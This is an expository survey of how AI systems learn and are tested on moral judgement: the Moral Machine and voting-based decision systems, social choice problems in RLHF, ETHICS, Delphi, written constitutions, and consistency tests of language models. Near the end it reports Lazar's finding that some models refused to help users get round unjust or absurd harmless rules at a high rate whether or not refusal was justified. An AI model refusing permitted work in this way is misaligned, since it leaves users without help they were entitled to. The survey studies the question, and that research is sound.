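The Moral Machine was originally meant to describe how people judge these cases. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that three of its researchers then helped propose using the answers to automate decisions. That proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people. The system would decide only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law left the choice open.

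They first fitted a separate model to each person. An option x is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women it affects and whether they are crossing legally. Person i has a list of weights βᵢ, and

P(i chooses x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

where Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model. A car with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the next step averages all the weights into one list, β̄. When a dilemma arises, the car chooses the option with the highest score β̄ · x.

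Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once they have this average, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, would accept the same winner. The averaging has already settled the old dispute over how to count votes, because the "voters" in the theorem are random variations on one average person, which leaves little room for voting rules to produce different results. Under this method, the three residents would get their detour even though they would vote against it.

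To see how much the averaging changed, the researchers compared its choices with those of a *Borda count*, in which each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging lost little on this data. But this comparison doesn't show whether the individual models are accurate, and each model's 23 weights were estimated from only about 14 answers. In a simulation with ten weights, the models picked the right collective winner 84.3% of the time when based on 30 answers per person and 92.4% when based on 100.

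Averaging also gives extra influence to people who answer consistently, because their fitted weights are larger and so count for more in the average.

Kim and colleagues' group model helps when each person has given few answers. It draws a person's weights from a bell curve around the average for their country, culture or region:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The table Σ records how much people in the group differ and which weights go together. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, a person's answer about one is evidence of how they weigh the other. Kim and colleagues illustrated this with 1,287 answers from 99 Danes, estimating the group's norms and each person's departures from them at the same time.

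An invented example shows how the estimates combine. Suppose the group's average weight on obeying the law is 2, with a variance of 1 between people. One person's own few answers suggest a weight of 6, but with a variance of 3, because there are so few. The model weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

(2 ÷ 1 + 6 ÷ 3) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 3) = 3

The model removes most of the difference between this person and the others before the votes are counted. This is sensible if the 6 was probably a fluke. But if she belongs to a minority with different values, the model should have compared her with that minority, and someone has to decide which groups to use.

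Response times give some independent support for the model. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model gave them a nearly even chance of choosing either side.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how often a minority gets its way when a machine averages everyone's weights. They imagined two groups, each with identical members, and treated each group's weights as an arrow of length one. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies between them, nearer to the majority's, and the minority's share of the disputed cases is

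(angle from majority to average) ÷ (angle from majority to minority)

For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority wins less than its share, and it loses most heavily where the groups disagree most. If groups can misreport their weights, the minority does even worse, because the majority can always find a report that moves the average exactly where it wants. The groups may never settle on stable reports, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

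If people answer honestly, however, averaging is better for this minority than an ordinary vote. If the whole population voted on each case, the 30% would lose every time. Choosing one person at random for each decision and following that person's weights would give the minority a 30% chance of deciding each case and leave nobody a reason to lie. But who dies in a crash would then depend on the random choice, and two identical crashes could end differently. Methods based on medians are harder to manipulate than averages. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula is enough and want the groups to deliberate as well.

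### One reward from people who disagree

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a program fits one reward function to all the comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The program usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when people actually hold different opinions.

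The central result is that the fitted reward ranks answers by a form of Borda count. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, answer y ranks above answer z exactly when

average chance that a random person prefers y to a random alternative

is higher for y than for z. Economists and statisticians knew versions of this long before language models existed, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) brought it to human feedback.

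In the taxi example, suppose 60% of residents prefer a fast setting and 40% prefer a moderate one. With only these two options, the fast setting wins. Now suppose the company adds a third setting that is almost identical to the moderate one but that everyone considers slightly worse.

| | Beats fast | Beats moderate | Beats near-copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
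| Moderate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Near-copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Moderate now has the highest average, so the fitted reward ranks it first, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people still prefer fast to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the general failure, in which Borda does not choose an option that beats every other one head to head. Near-copies are especially common among answers from language models, which often repeat an answer in different words. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that a reweighted version of the fit, from 2025, can satisfy a formal requirement of robustness to copies.

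Developers can also change the winner without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many replace the votes on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, so fast comes first again. Neither ranking is obviously wrong. Borda favours compromises that few people strongly oppose, which may be what a city wants from its taxis. Critics complain that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

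Simple reward functions can also fail basic requirements for combining judgements. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) tested rewards that are weighted sums of attributes against two such requirements. The first, *Pareto optimality*, is that if everyone ranks a above b, the reward should too. The second is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward should produce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the standard method of fitting these rewards fails both, as does a wide class of similar methods. The proof uses two almost identical options, one of which everyone slightly prefers. With only a few weights to adjust, the method gets this small difference wrong because it is fitting larger differences elsewhere.

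Averaging individual models can't fail in this way, because if a scores above b under every person's weights, it also does under the average of those weights. Noothigattu and colleagues' method therefore keeps a guarantee that can be lost when everyone's answers are pooled into one fit. But it has trouble with minorities, and each person must answer enough questions to fit a model of their own. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different way to fit a single weighted sum, which breaks both requirements less often than the standard method on simulated and real data.

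A single score also doesn't show how divided people were. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score two answers about as far apart when people disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. A language model trained on these scores then learns to take a firm position whether or not people agree.

### Keeping several value systems apart

One alternative is to combine people's judgements later, or not at all. *Distributional Preference Learning* includes a method for detecting when unrecorded differences between people may be affecting the comparisons, so a developer can investigate before settling on one answer. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains directly on how often people prefer one answer to another, without using a single score. In the taxi example it would choose fast, which no alternative beats.

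In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into clusters, each with its own value weights and policy. As in their earlier work on routes, people weight the values differently but share one definition of what serves each value. The method learns from people's comparisons of whole trips, both on each value separately and overall.

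Two measures help decide how many clusters to use. *Representativeness* is the average share of comparisons on which a person agrees with the weights of their cluster. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so a low figure suggests that they could merge. The three residents would form two clusters, one at 1 minute and one at 10. A single cluster at 4 would misrepresent all of them on some detours.

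The researchers tested the method only on simulated societies. It also suits decisions about passengers' comfort, where each passenger can have a car with their own cluster's policy, better than decisions about cyclists' safety. Cyclists can't choose which cluster's car overtakes them, so rules about their safety still require a single decision. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that MaxMin-RLHF and other methods that take account of groups during training can still end up selecting one target for everybody.

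### Certain deaths and real risks

Critics of the Moral Machine object that real cars hardly ever face its dilemmas. In its pictures, the car has full information about who everyone is and exactly who will die. The site also left out the option to slow down and stop safely, because respondents could have used it to avoid the hard choice. For an actual car, approaching the crossing at a sensible speed would usually matter far more than the choice of whom to hit.

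In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) reply that simple cases isolate the principles people care about, and that even one such crash could have a massive effect on public opinion. They also argue that the same trade-offs arise as small risks spread over millions of miles. For example, when a car drives between a lorry and a cyclist, the room it leaves each one shifts risk from one to the other.

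In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two programs for self-driving cars would each reduce total deaths to 20.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 |

The strong preference for saving more lives doesn't favour either A or B, because the totals are equal. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers might favour A, if cyclists count as pedestrians. But many people would also object to B because it cuts passenger deaths by 99% and cyclist deaths by only 5%. No Moral Machine dilemma included the risks people already faced, so the data can't be used to measure this objection. An engineer could multiply the Moral Machine's weights by probabilities, but that assumes people judge a 1% risk of death as exactly a hundredth as bad as certain death, which the experiment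 didn't test. Awad and colleagues accept that their data don't solve the problem of distributing risk, and call the data a starting point for studying it.

Another objection is that lay people know too little to settle such questions. Awad and colleagues agree that policy experts should decide, but argue that experts need to know the public's views, if only to explain why they depart from them.

### Attributes a car may not use

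The Moral Machine also gave respondents no way to say that a car should ignore someone's age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked British and American samples the questions with and without a third option of treating both groups equally. When respondents had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

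Awad and colleagues argued, in a reply printed with the criticism, that the third option was more attractive because only the first two mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, where the third option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

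The reply also drew on unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common position was equality for gender, fitness and social status, but visitors still favoured the young. The sliders started near each visitor's estimated preference instead of at the midpoint, which may have kept some people close to their earlier choices. Both sets of evidence suggest that most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They conflict on age, and differences in wording and in who took part could each explain why.

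Public rules may exclude an attribute even when people want it to count. In 2017 a German government commission issued an ethics code for automated driving. Its rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, as the Moral Machine's respondents did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the respondents' preference for sparing the young, one of their three strongest. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues don't claim that the code should follow public preference, but they warn of a strong backlash if a car that gives children no special status kills a child.

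An automatic voter could comply with rule 9 by removing the weights on age, sex, fitness and status before averaging. It would still take into account the number of people and whether they were crossing legally. Bigman and Gray's participants seem to want a car like this, since 89.9% chose one that used only features of the situation over one that also used age, gender and status. Removing the weights isn't quite enough, however, because an attribute such as expected years of life lost would reintroduce age indirectly.

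The respondents could not have drawn up the list of permitted attributes. The Moral Machine's questions left out race, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that this omission was an ethical choice. Bigman and Gray add that forced choices between black and white victims might well have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want cars to discriminate by race.

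### A food charity's own voters

WeBuildAI, a project by Lee and colleagues, applied automated voting to a decision that allows more time. The Pittsburgh non-profit 412 Food Rescue decides which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the result: representatives of donors and recipient organisations, volunteers who deliver the food, and the charity's employees.

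The voters built their own models by comparing pairs of possible recipients. Many answered up to 100 questions, compared with about 14 for the average Moral Machine visitor. Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of comparisons correctly, and they describe the voters as well informed and exceptionally thoughtful. A few dozen people who do the work can understand deliveries much better than a million strangers understand crashes.

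A Borda count then combined the models' rankings. Points depend only on rank, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights, as they would in an average. This avoids one fault of the automatic voter for cars, but not all of them. Feffer and colleagues note that Borda counts are also open to strategic voting. A volunteer who wanted a nearby pantry to win could teach her model to rank its closest rival last. Somebody must also decide how many voters each group should have, and the people who eat the food are represented only by the organisations that serve them.

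## Teaching language models moral judgement and testing the result

The voters at 412 Food Rescue compared recipients using a list of attributes chosen beforehand. A *language model*, a program that learns to continue text, doesn't need such a list. If a passenger tells a driverless taxi that his daughter is struggling to breathe, a language model can take this into account even if no engineer planned for it. But whether the taxi speeds up depends on how the model weighs a minute saved against the risk to cyclists. The model can acquire this weighting from the general text it is trained on, from people's verdicts and comparisons, or from written principles.

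### General text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which nobody has to label. The collection includes advice columns, court reports and arguments about speed cameras, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what people praise and blame.

A language model's moral judgements can match people's closely. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall exactly together. This match can't be attributed to training on general text alone, because GPT-3.5 had also learned from human feedback.

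The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, asks why models pick up good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning. Numerical trade-offs are probably harder to pick up, because people often write that speeding is dangerous but hardly ever write how many minutes saved would justify a one in ten million risk of death. The text includes both official guidance on the value of a statistical life and drivers boasting about their journey times, and the wording of a question may determine which one a model's answer resembles.

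### Labelled verdicts

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for measuring how well language models know basic moral concepts. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the examples. Other workers labelled the examples again, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

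| Part | What the model judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Red hair is no reason to treat a job applicant differently |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits an action | Returning excess change is honest |
| Duty | Whether an excuse or a supposed responsibility is reasonable | "The dog was walked 30 minutes ago" excuses someone from walking it now |
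| Well-being | Which of two events is more pleasant | Eating a sour apple is better than eating a detergent pod |
| Common sense | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way | Breaking into a building is wrong |

For common sense, a model's score is the share of labels it predicts correctly, and for well-being it is the share of pairs it ranks as people do. The justice, virtue and duty examples come in related groups, and a model gets credit only when it classifies every example in a group correctly. Many examples come in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels, so that a model can't succeed by reacting to single words. The models of 2020 scored low, though Hendrycks and colleagues considered the results promising.

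ETHICS deliberately leaves out moral dilemmas. Laidlaw and Russell proved that obvious decisions can't show how someone weighs one error against another. A model could therefore label every example in ETHICS correctly whether it treated a cyclist's life as worth ten minutes or ten million hours. Hendrycks and colleagues said the dataset was large enough to measure a model's moral knowledge but not to supply it.

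A year later, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) did try to supply it. They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers. Delphi matched the workers' judgements on 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, the best-known general model of the time.

Delphi could handle some trade-offs. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. These answers put the value of the bear's life between a child's pleasure and a child's life, much as the driver's choices put V between two limits. The limits for the bear are so far apart that almost everyone would accept them.

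The public sent Delphi's website more than four million queries, which drew sensible answers but also exposed biases and inconsistencies. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of the judgements people make, not of what is right. But a user who asks about an action and is told "it's wrong" will naturally take that as a verdict. Jiang and colleagues also discuss the objection that such answers reinforce particular values, and ask whether contradictory judgements from many people can yield a consistent procedure. The 92.8% figure doesn't address either problem, because it counts the crowdworkers' label as correct by definition.

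Lazar is harsher about this period. He thought most machine ethics was a waste of time because the systems were nowhere near able to notice what mattered morally in a situation. He also points out that anyone who has reduced a real choice to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters. This applies even more to a phrase as short as "killing a bear".

General models have improved greatly since then. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that general text, training to follow instructions and human feedback were enough for a certain kind of moral reasoning. Schröder and colleagues reported that by 2025 people rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o slightly above that of an expert ethicist. Specialised training still had some advantage, since a 2025 paper on Delphi reported that Delphi substantially outperformed GPT-4. That paper also recommended combining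 such models with explicit moral theories, because Delphi had inherited the biases of its training data.

Whatever the model, a verdict on one action has to carry over to others. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how this depends on which actions a machine treats as similar. In the simplest version of their mathematics, with one labelled action, the prediction is

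score of new action = similarity to labelled action × score of labelled action

Suppose a household robot gets a score of −3 for stealing sweets. If it rates stealing money as 0.8 similar, it will predict a score of −2.4 and probably not steal the money. But if it rates buying sweets as equally similar, because both involve sweets, it will avoid that too. In experiments, machines whose similarity judgements were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on new actions.

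### Comparisons by raters

For reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbot developers ask raters to compare responses instead of giving verdicts. The model learns the raters' trade-offs through a reward fitted to these comparisons, without anyone writing the trade-offs down.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of raters prefer an answer with a safety warning to the same answer without one, and 60% prefer an answer to a version twice as long that says the same thing. The formula for pairwise comparisons gives the warning ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 units of reward and halving the length ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. The warning is therefore worth about two halvings, so a model trained on this reward would make an answer up to four times as long to include one, although no rater considered that trade-off.

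A developer could calculate the rate in this example, but real reward models are neural networks, with no separate weight for safety or length. Accuracy, kindness, caution and flattery all affect the same score, so a developer has to vary the answers and measure how the score changes to find out how much added kindness makes up for a loss of accuracy.

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden priorities of this kind in finished models. They took 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums about careers, friendship and relationships. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers sorted these values into four groups. Then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose an option in every dilemma. All three consistently put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. Reversing the order of the options left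 about 92.5% of their choices unchanged.

This result doesn't show that raters caused the preference, since general text could also have caused it. It also doesn't compare models with people, only values with one another. On a careers forum, the option that offers growth may often be the better one to recommend.

### Principles in words

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It prohibits a few actions absolutely. In other cases, Claude is meant to weigh considerations such as privacy, people's freedom to run their own lives and the prevention of harm, which the constitution describes in words without giving them numerical weights.

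A written principle can shape a model in several ways. In Anthropic's original method, from 2022, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle. It then used principles to choose between pairs of answers, a task previously done by human raters. Those choices trained a reward model, which still gave each answer a single score.

People can read and dispute a constitution, which they can't do with a reward model. But a principle such as "weigh the passenger's urgency against the safety of others" doesn't specify V. Two models could both follow it, with one accepting a one in a million risk of death to save ten minutes and the other accepting only one in a billion. How a model interprets the principle will depend on the text and feedback it learned from earlier.

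Lazar argues that AI agents will have to interpret their instructions. They will meet too many situations for any list of rules to cover, so any set of instructions will be incomplete and ambiguous. He and his colleagues tested one aspect of this by asking models to help users get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusal was justified, and xAI's Grok helped almost indiscriminately. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished better between cases where refusal was justified and cases where it wasn't.

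Lazar blames the GPT result on OpenAI's written specification, which he thinks instructs the models to defer to authority. If he is right, written principles can make a model's behaviour much worse as well as much better. But Gemini also did well, and Google's training seems to him less focused on moral judgement than Anthropic's, so a document like Anthropic's may not be necessary for good results.

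### Testing on unseen cases

A taxi company that wants to know whether a language model weighs speed against risk as people do should test it on cases it wasn't trained on, reword those cases, and check that its answers are consistent with each other. The company should also check whether the model is uncertain where people are, and compare the reasons it gives with theirs. Researchers have run tests of each kind, mostly on subjects other than driving. Newer models have since surpassed all the ones they tested, so the failures they found may not persist, but the methods still apply.

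Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about a car with failed brakes. In January 2026 he reported results for 75 configurations of language models, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 newly generated dilemmas. He calculated the effects of the same nine factors as in the original experiment and measured how far each model was from people:

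D = √[(model's effect of age − people's effect of age)² + … ], with one term for each factor

The effect of age on people's judgements was 0.49. If a model matched people on the other eight factors but had an age effect of either 0.89 or 0.09, the distance D would be 0.40, so D doesn't show whether a model gives age too much weight or too little.

Larger models' judgements were closer to people's. The distance was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Size explained half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people's judgements, especially among small models. After Takemoto controlled for size, newer models were no closer than older ones, though nearly all of the models came out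 in 2024 and 2025.

A model whose answers are closer to people's isn't necessarily better. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore gender and status, and a model that did so would be further from the Moral Machine average than one that reproduced its slight preference for sparing women. Although the dilemmas were new, the pattern of human answers had been public since 2018, and larger models may have memorized more of what people wrote about it. The taxi company would do better to write its own cases and collect people's answers to them, without publishing either before the test.

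### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to what a sentence means or only to how it looks. They took 30 of Dillion's scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, in ways that greatly changed the meaning. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They warned both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake.

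| Original action → reworded action | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

In Wynn's terms, GPT-4o-mini treated shaming an elder and shaving an elder as almost the same action. The other models also changed their ratings less than people did.

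| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a Llama model further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. It did no better than the original model.

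The models could have achieved their high correlations for the original actions just by telling good actions from bad ones, without judging how good or bad each was. People rated 16 of the 30 actions clearly good and the other 14 clearly bad, so a rater who gave 1 to every good action and −1 to every bad one would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages.

Some of the reworded actions are absurd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and all four models are old or small by 2026 standards. As Schröder and colleagues acknowledge, larger models make fewer mistakes with opposites and negations, and today's best models would probably not confuse "shaving" with "shaming". The method is still useful. For example, the taxi test could replace "surgery" with "surfing" in "the passenger is late for surgery".

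The opposite check rewords a case while keeping its morally relevant features the same. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%. Lazar's own group added distractions to 1,000 cases and found that capable models still identified the same morally relevant features. Both findings could be right, since a model may identify the right features but weigh them differently.

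### Answers that fit together

If a model has an exchange rate, or even a rough ranking of what is worse, its judgements should not contradict each other. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave the model pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

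Wasson and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of the seven principles. They used six sets of violations, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 answers per model. They didn't need to repeat the questions, because they could read the probability that the model's first word would be "1" or "2".

The tests, run between January and April 2026, covered five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. A set passed the basic test if some ranking of the principles agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the basic test, but only eight passed a stricter one, which required a probability of at least 90% for every answer. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the basic test on 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one on six.

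Passing 36 sets out of 60 is much better than chance. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 answers, only about one set in 416 would be consistent. The models' choices clearly had some structure, but it often depended on the order of presentation, which is irrelevant. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed how the set failed, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven, but ranked it second least bad when the order was reversed. Reversing the order is an essential check because a model that always chose the first option could pass the basic test perfectly if the researchers always listed the principles in the same sequence.

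A model could also have several rankings and use a different one each time, as a person with mixed feelings might. Wasson and colleagues tested for this separately, and only 13 of the 60 sets fitted this pattern.

Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets produced a consistent ranking for four of the five models, with physical care first. An invented example with three violations shows how averaging can create an order that was absent from the original answers. The table gives the probability of judging the first violation in each pair worse than the second.

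| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In set 1, A is worse than B and B is worse than C, but C is worse than A. Set 2 reverses each of these comparisons. Neither set has a consistent ranking, but averaging them ranks A worst, then B, then C. Any study that reports only a model's average preferences could likewise show a ranking that the underlying preferences don't have, including studies that find that models and people agree.

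The models had to answer without reasoning first because the method uses the probabilities of the first word. Claude was excluded because Anthropic doesn't provide those probabilities. Reasoning might well make the answers more consistent. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of presentation, and Wasson and colleagues didn't test whether models are less consistent than people.

Lazar describes another test that comes closer to measuring exchange rates. He and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each offering more of some good than the one before, and had models compare every statement, or rung, with 30 other statements. The higher the rung, the more often a coherent model should choose it. In the taxi example, the rungs could be minutes saved, and a model that would accept a given risk to save five minutes should also accept it to save ten. The best models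 scored between 70 and 80% for coherence, while a model trained only on general text scored 10%.

### Disagreement and indecision

A model can be perfectly consistent and still have different priorities from people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same pairs of patients that people had judged in earlier kidney studies. They presented the work at a conference in June 2026, but tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3, two DeepSeek models and several versions of Gemini.

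The models usually agreed with the majority of people when patients differed only in age or drinking. They agreed less often when patients differed in their number of dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. When the researchers combined age, drinking and general health, every model agreed with people about the two highest-priority and the two lowest-priority kinds of patient. For the kinds in between, people generally put age before drinking, but many of the models put drinking first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age and health, and the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People were more flexible and would sometimes pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had a serious illness.

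The models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people used it regularly and models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Hosseini suggests in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a university news report on the study, that people may hesitate because they don't want to accept agency over the outcome. A machine's lack of hesitation could then be an advantage in some settings, but not where it hides real disagreement.

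The comparison sets repeated answers from one model against single answers from many people. One person who always gave the same answer would seem steady, not overconfident. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a company would use one model for everyone, so its answers should reflect the spread of opinion. That is reasonable, but choosing the less popular patient 17% of the time would be a poor way to do this. A model could instead output an estimate that about one person in six would choose the other patient, which would represent the disagreement better and leave the decision to someone else.

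Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of models' verdicts with the spread of people's on 1,618 real dilemmas, each judged by many people. Models matched people only where people largely agreed, and the match got much worse as disagreement grew. A test that leaves out controversial cases, as ETHICS did, would not show this.

Training language models on human choices helps them predict those choices on average. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 kidney-allocation decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, so a language model had no advantage once someone had listed the attributes.

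The trained models also began to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. This may be little better than chance. If people toss a coin on 30% of questions, as in McElfresh's first study, about 70% of randomly placed tosses will fall where the person chose a patient. However, the models' input described only the two patients, not the person whose answer they were predicting. The taxi company should therefore check which cases a model leaves undecided, as well as how many.

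### Reasons as well as verdicts

Two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons and then disagree about the next case. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise most evaluations for checking only whether models match human judgements. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the danger that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports on a 2026 paper in *Nature* that sets out how to test for genuine moral competence. The paper argues that evidence of such competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale.

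One test is whether people accept a model's reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of American adults compared moral explanations by people and by GPT-4, at first without knowing that a machine had written any of them. According to Schröder and colleagues, participants judged GPT-4's explanations more rational and trustworthy than people's.

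In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) also asked participants to guess who had written each justification. The justifications came from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct guess and were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. For the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the newer model than with people. But overall they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whether or not that belief was correct.

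Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. However, participants were guessing the source, so some may have attributed an argument to a machine because they disliked it. Assigning the labels "human" and "AI" at random would separate the two explanations. The agreement score also combined the verdict with the justification, so the model may have scored higher partly because it gave the more popular verdict. Either way, people's acceptance of an argument is a poor test of its reasons, because length, typing errors and the use of "I" all affected whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

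*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) proposes examining a model's moral reasoning in parts. The model should identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, combine those reasons into a judgement and recognise when information is missing. Lazar reports that judges who didn't know the source of each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's, although irrelevant detail in the cases reduced the models' advantage.

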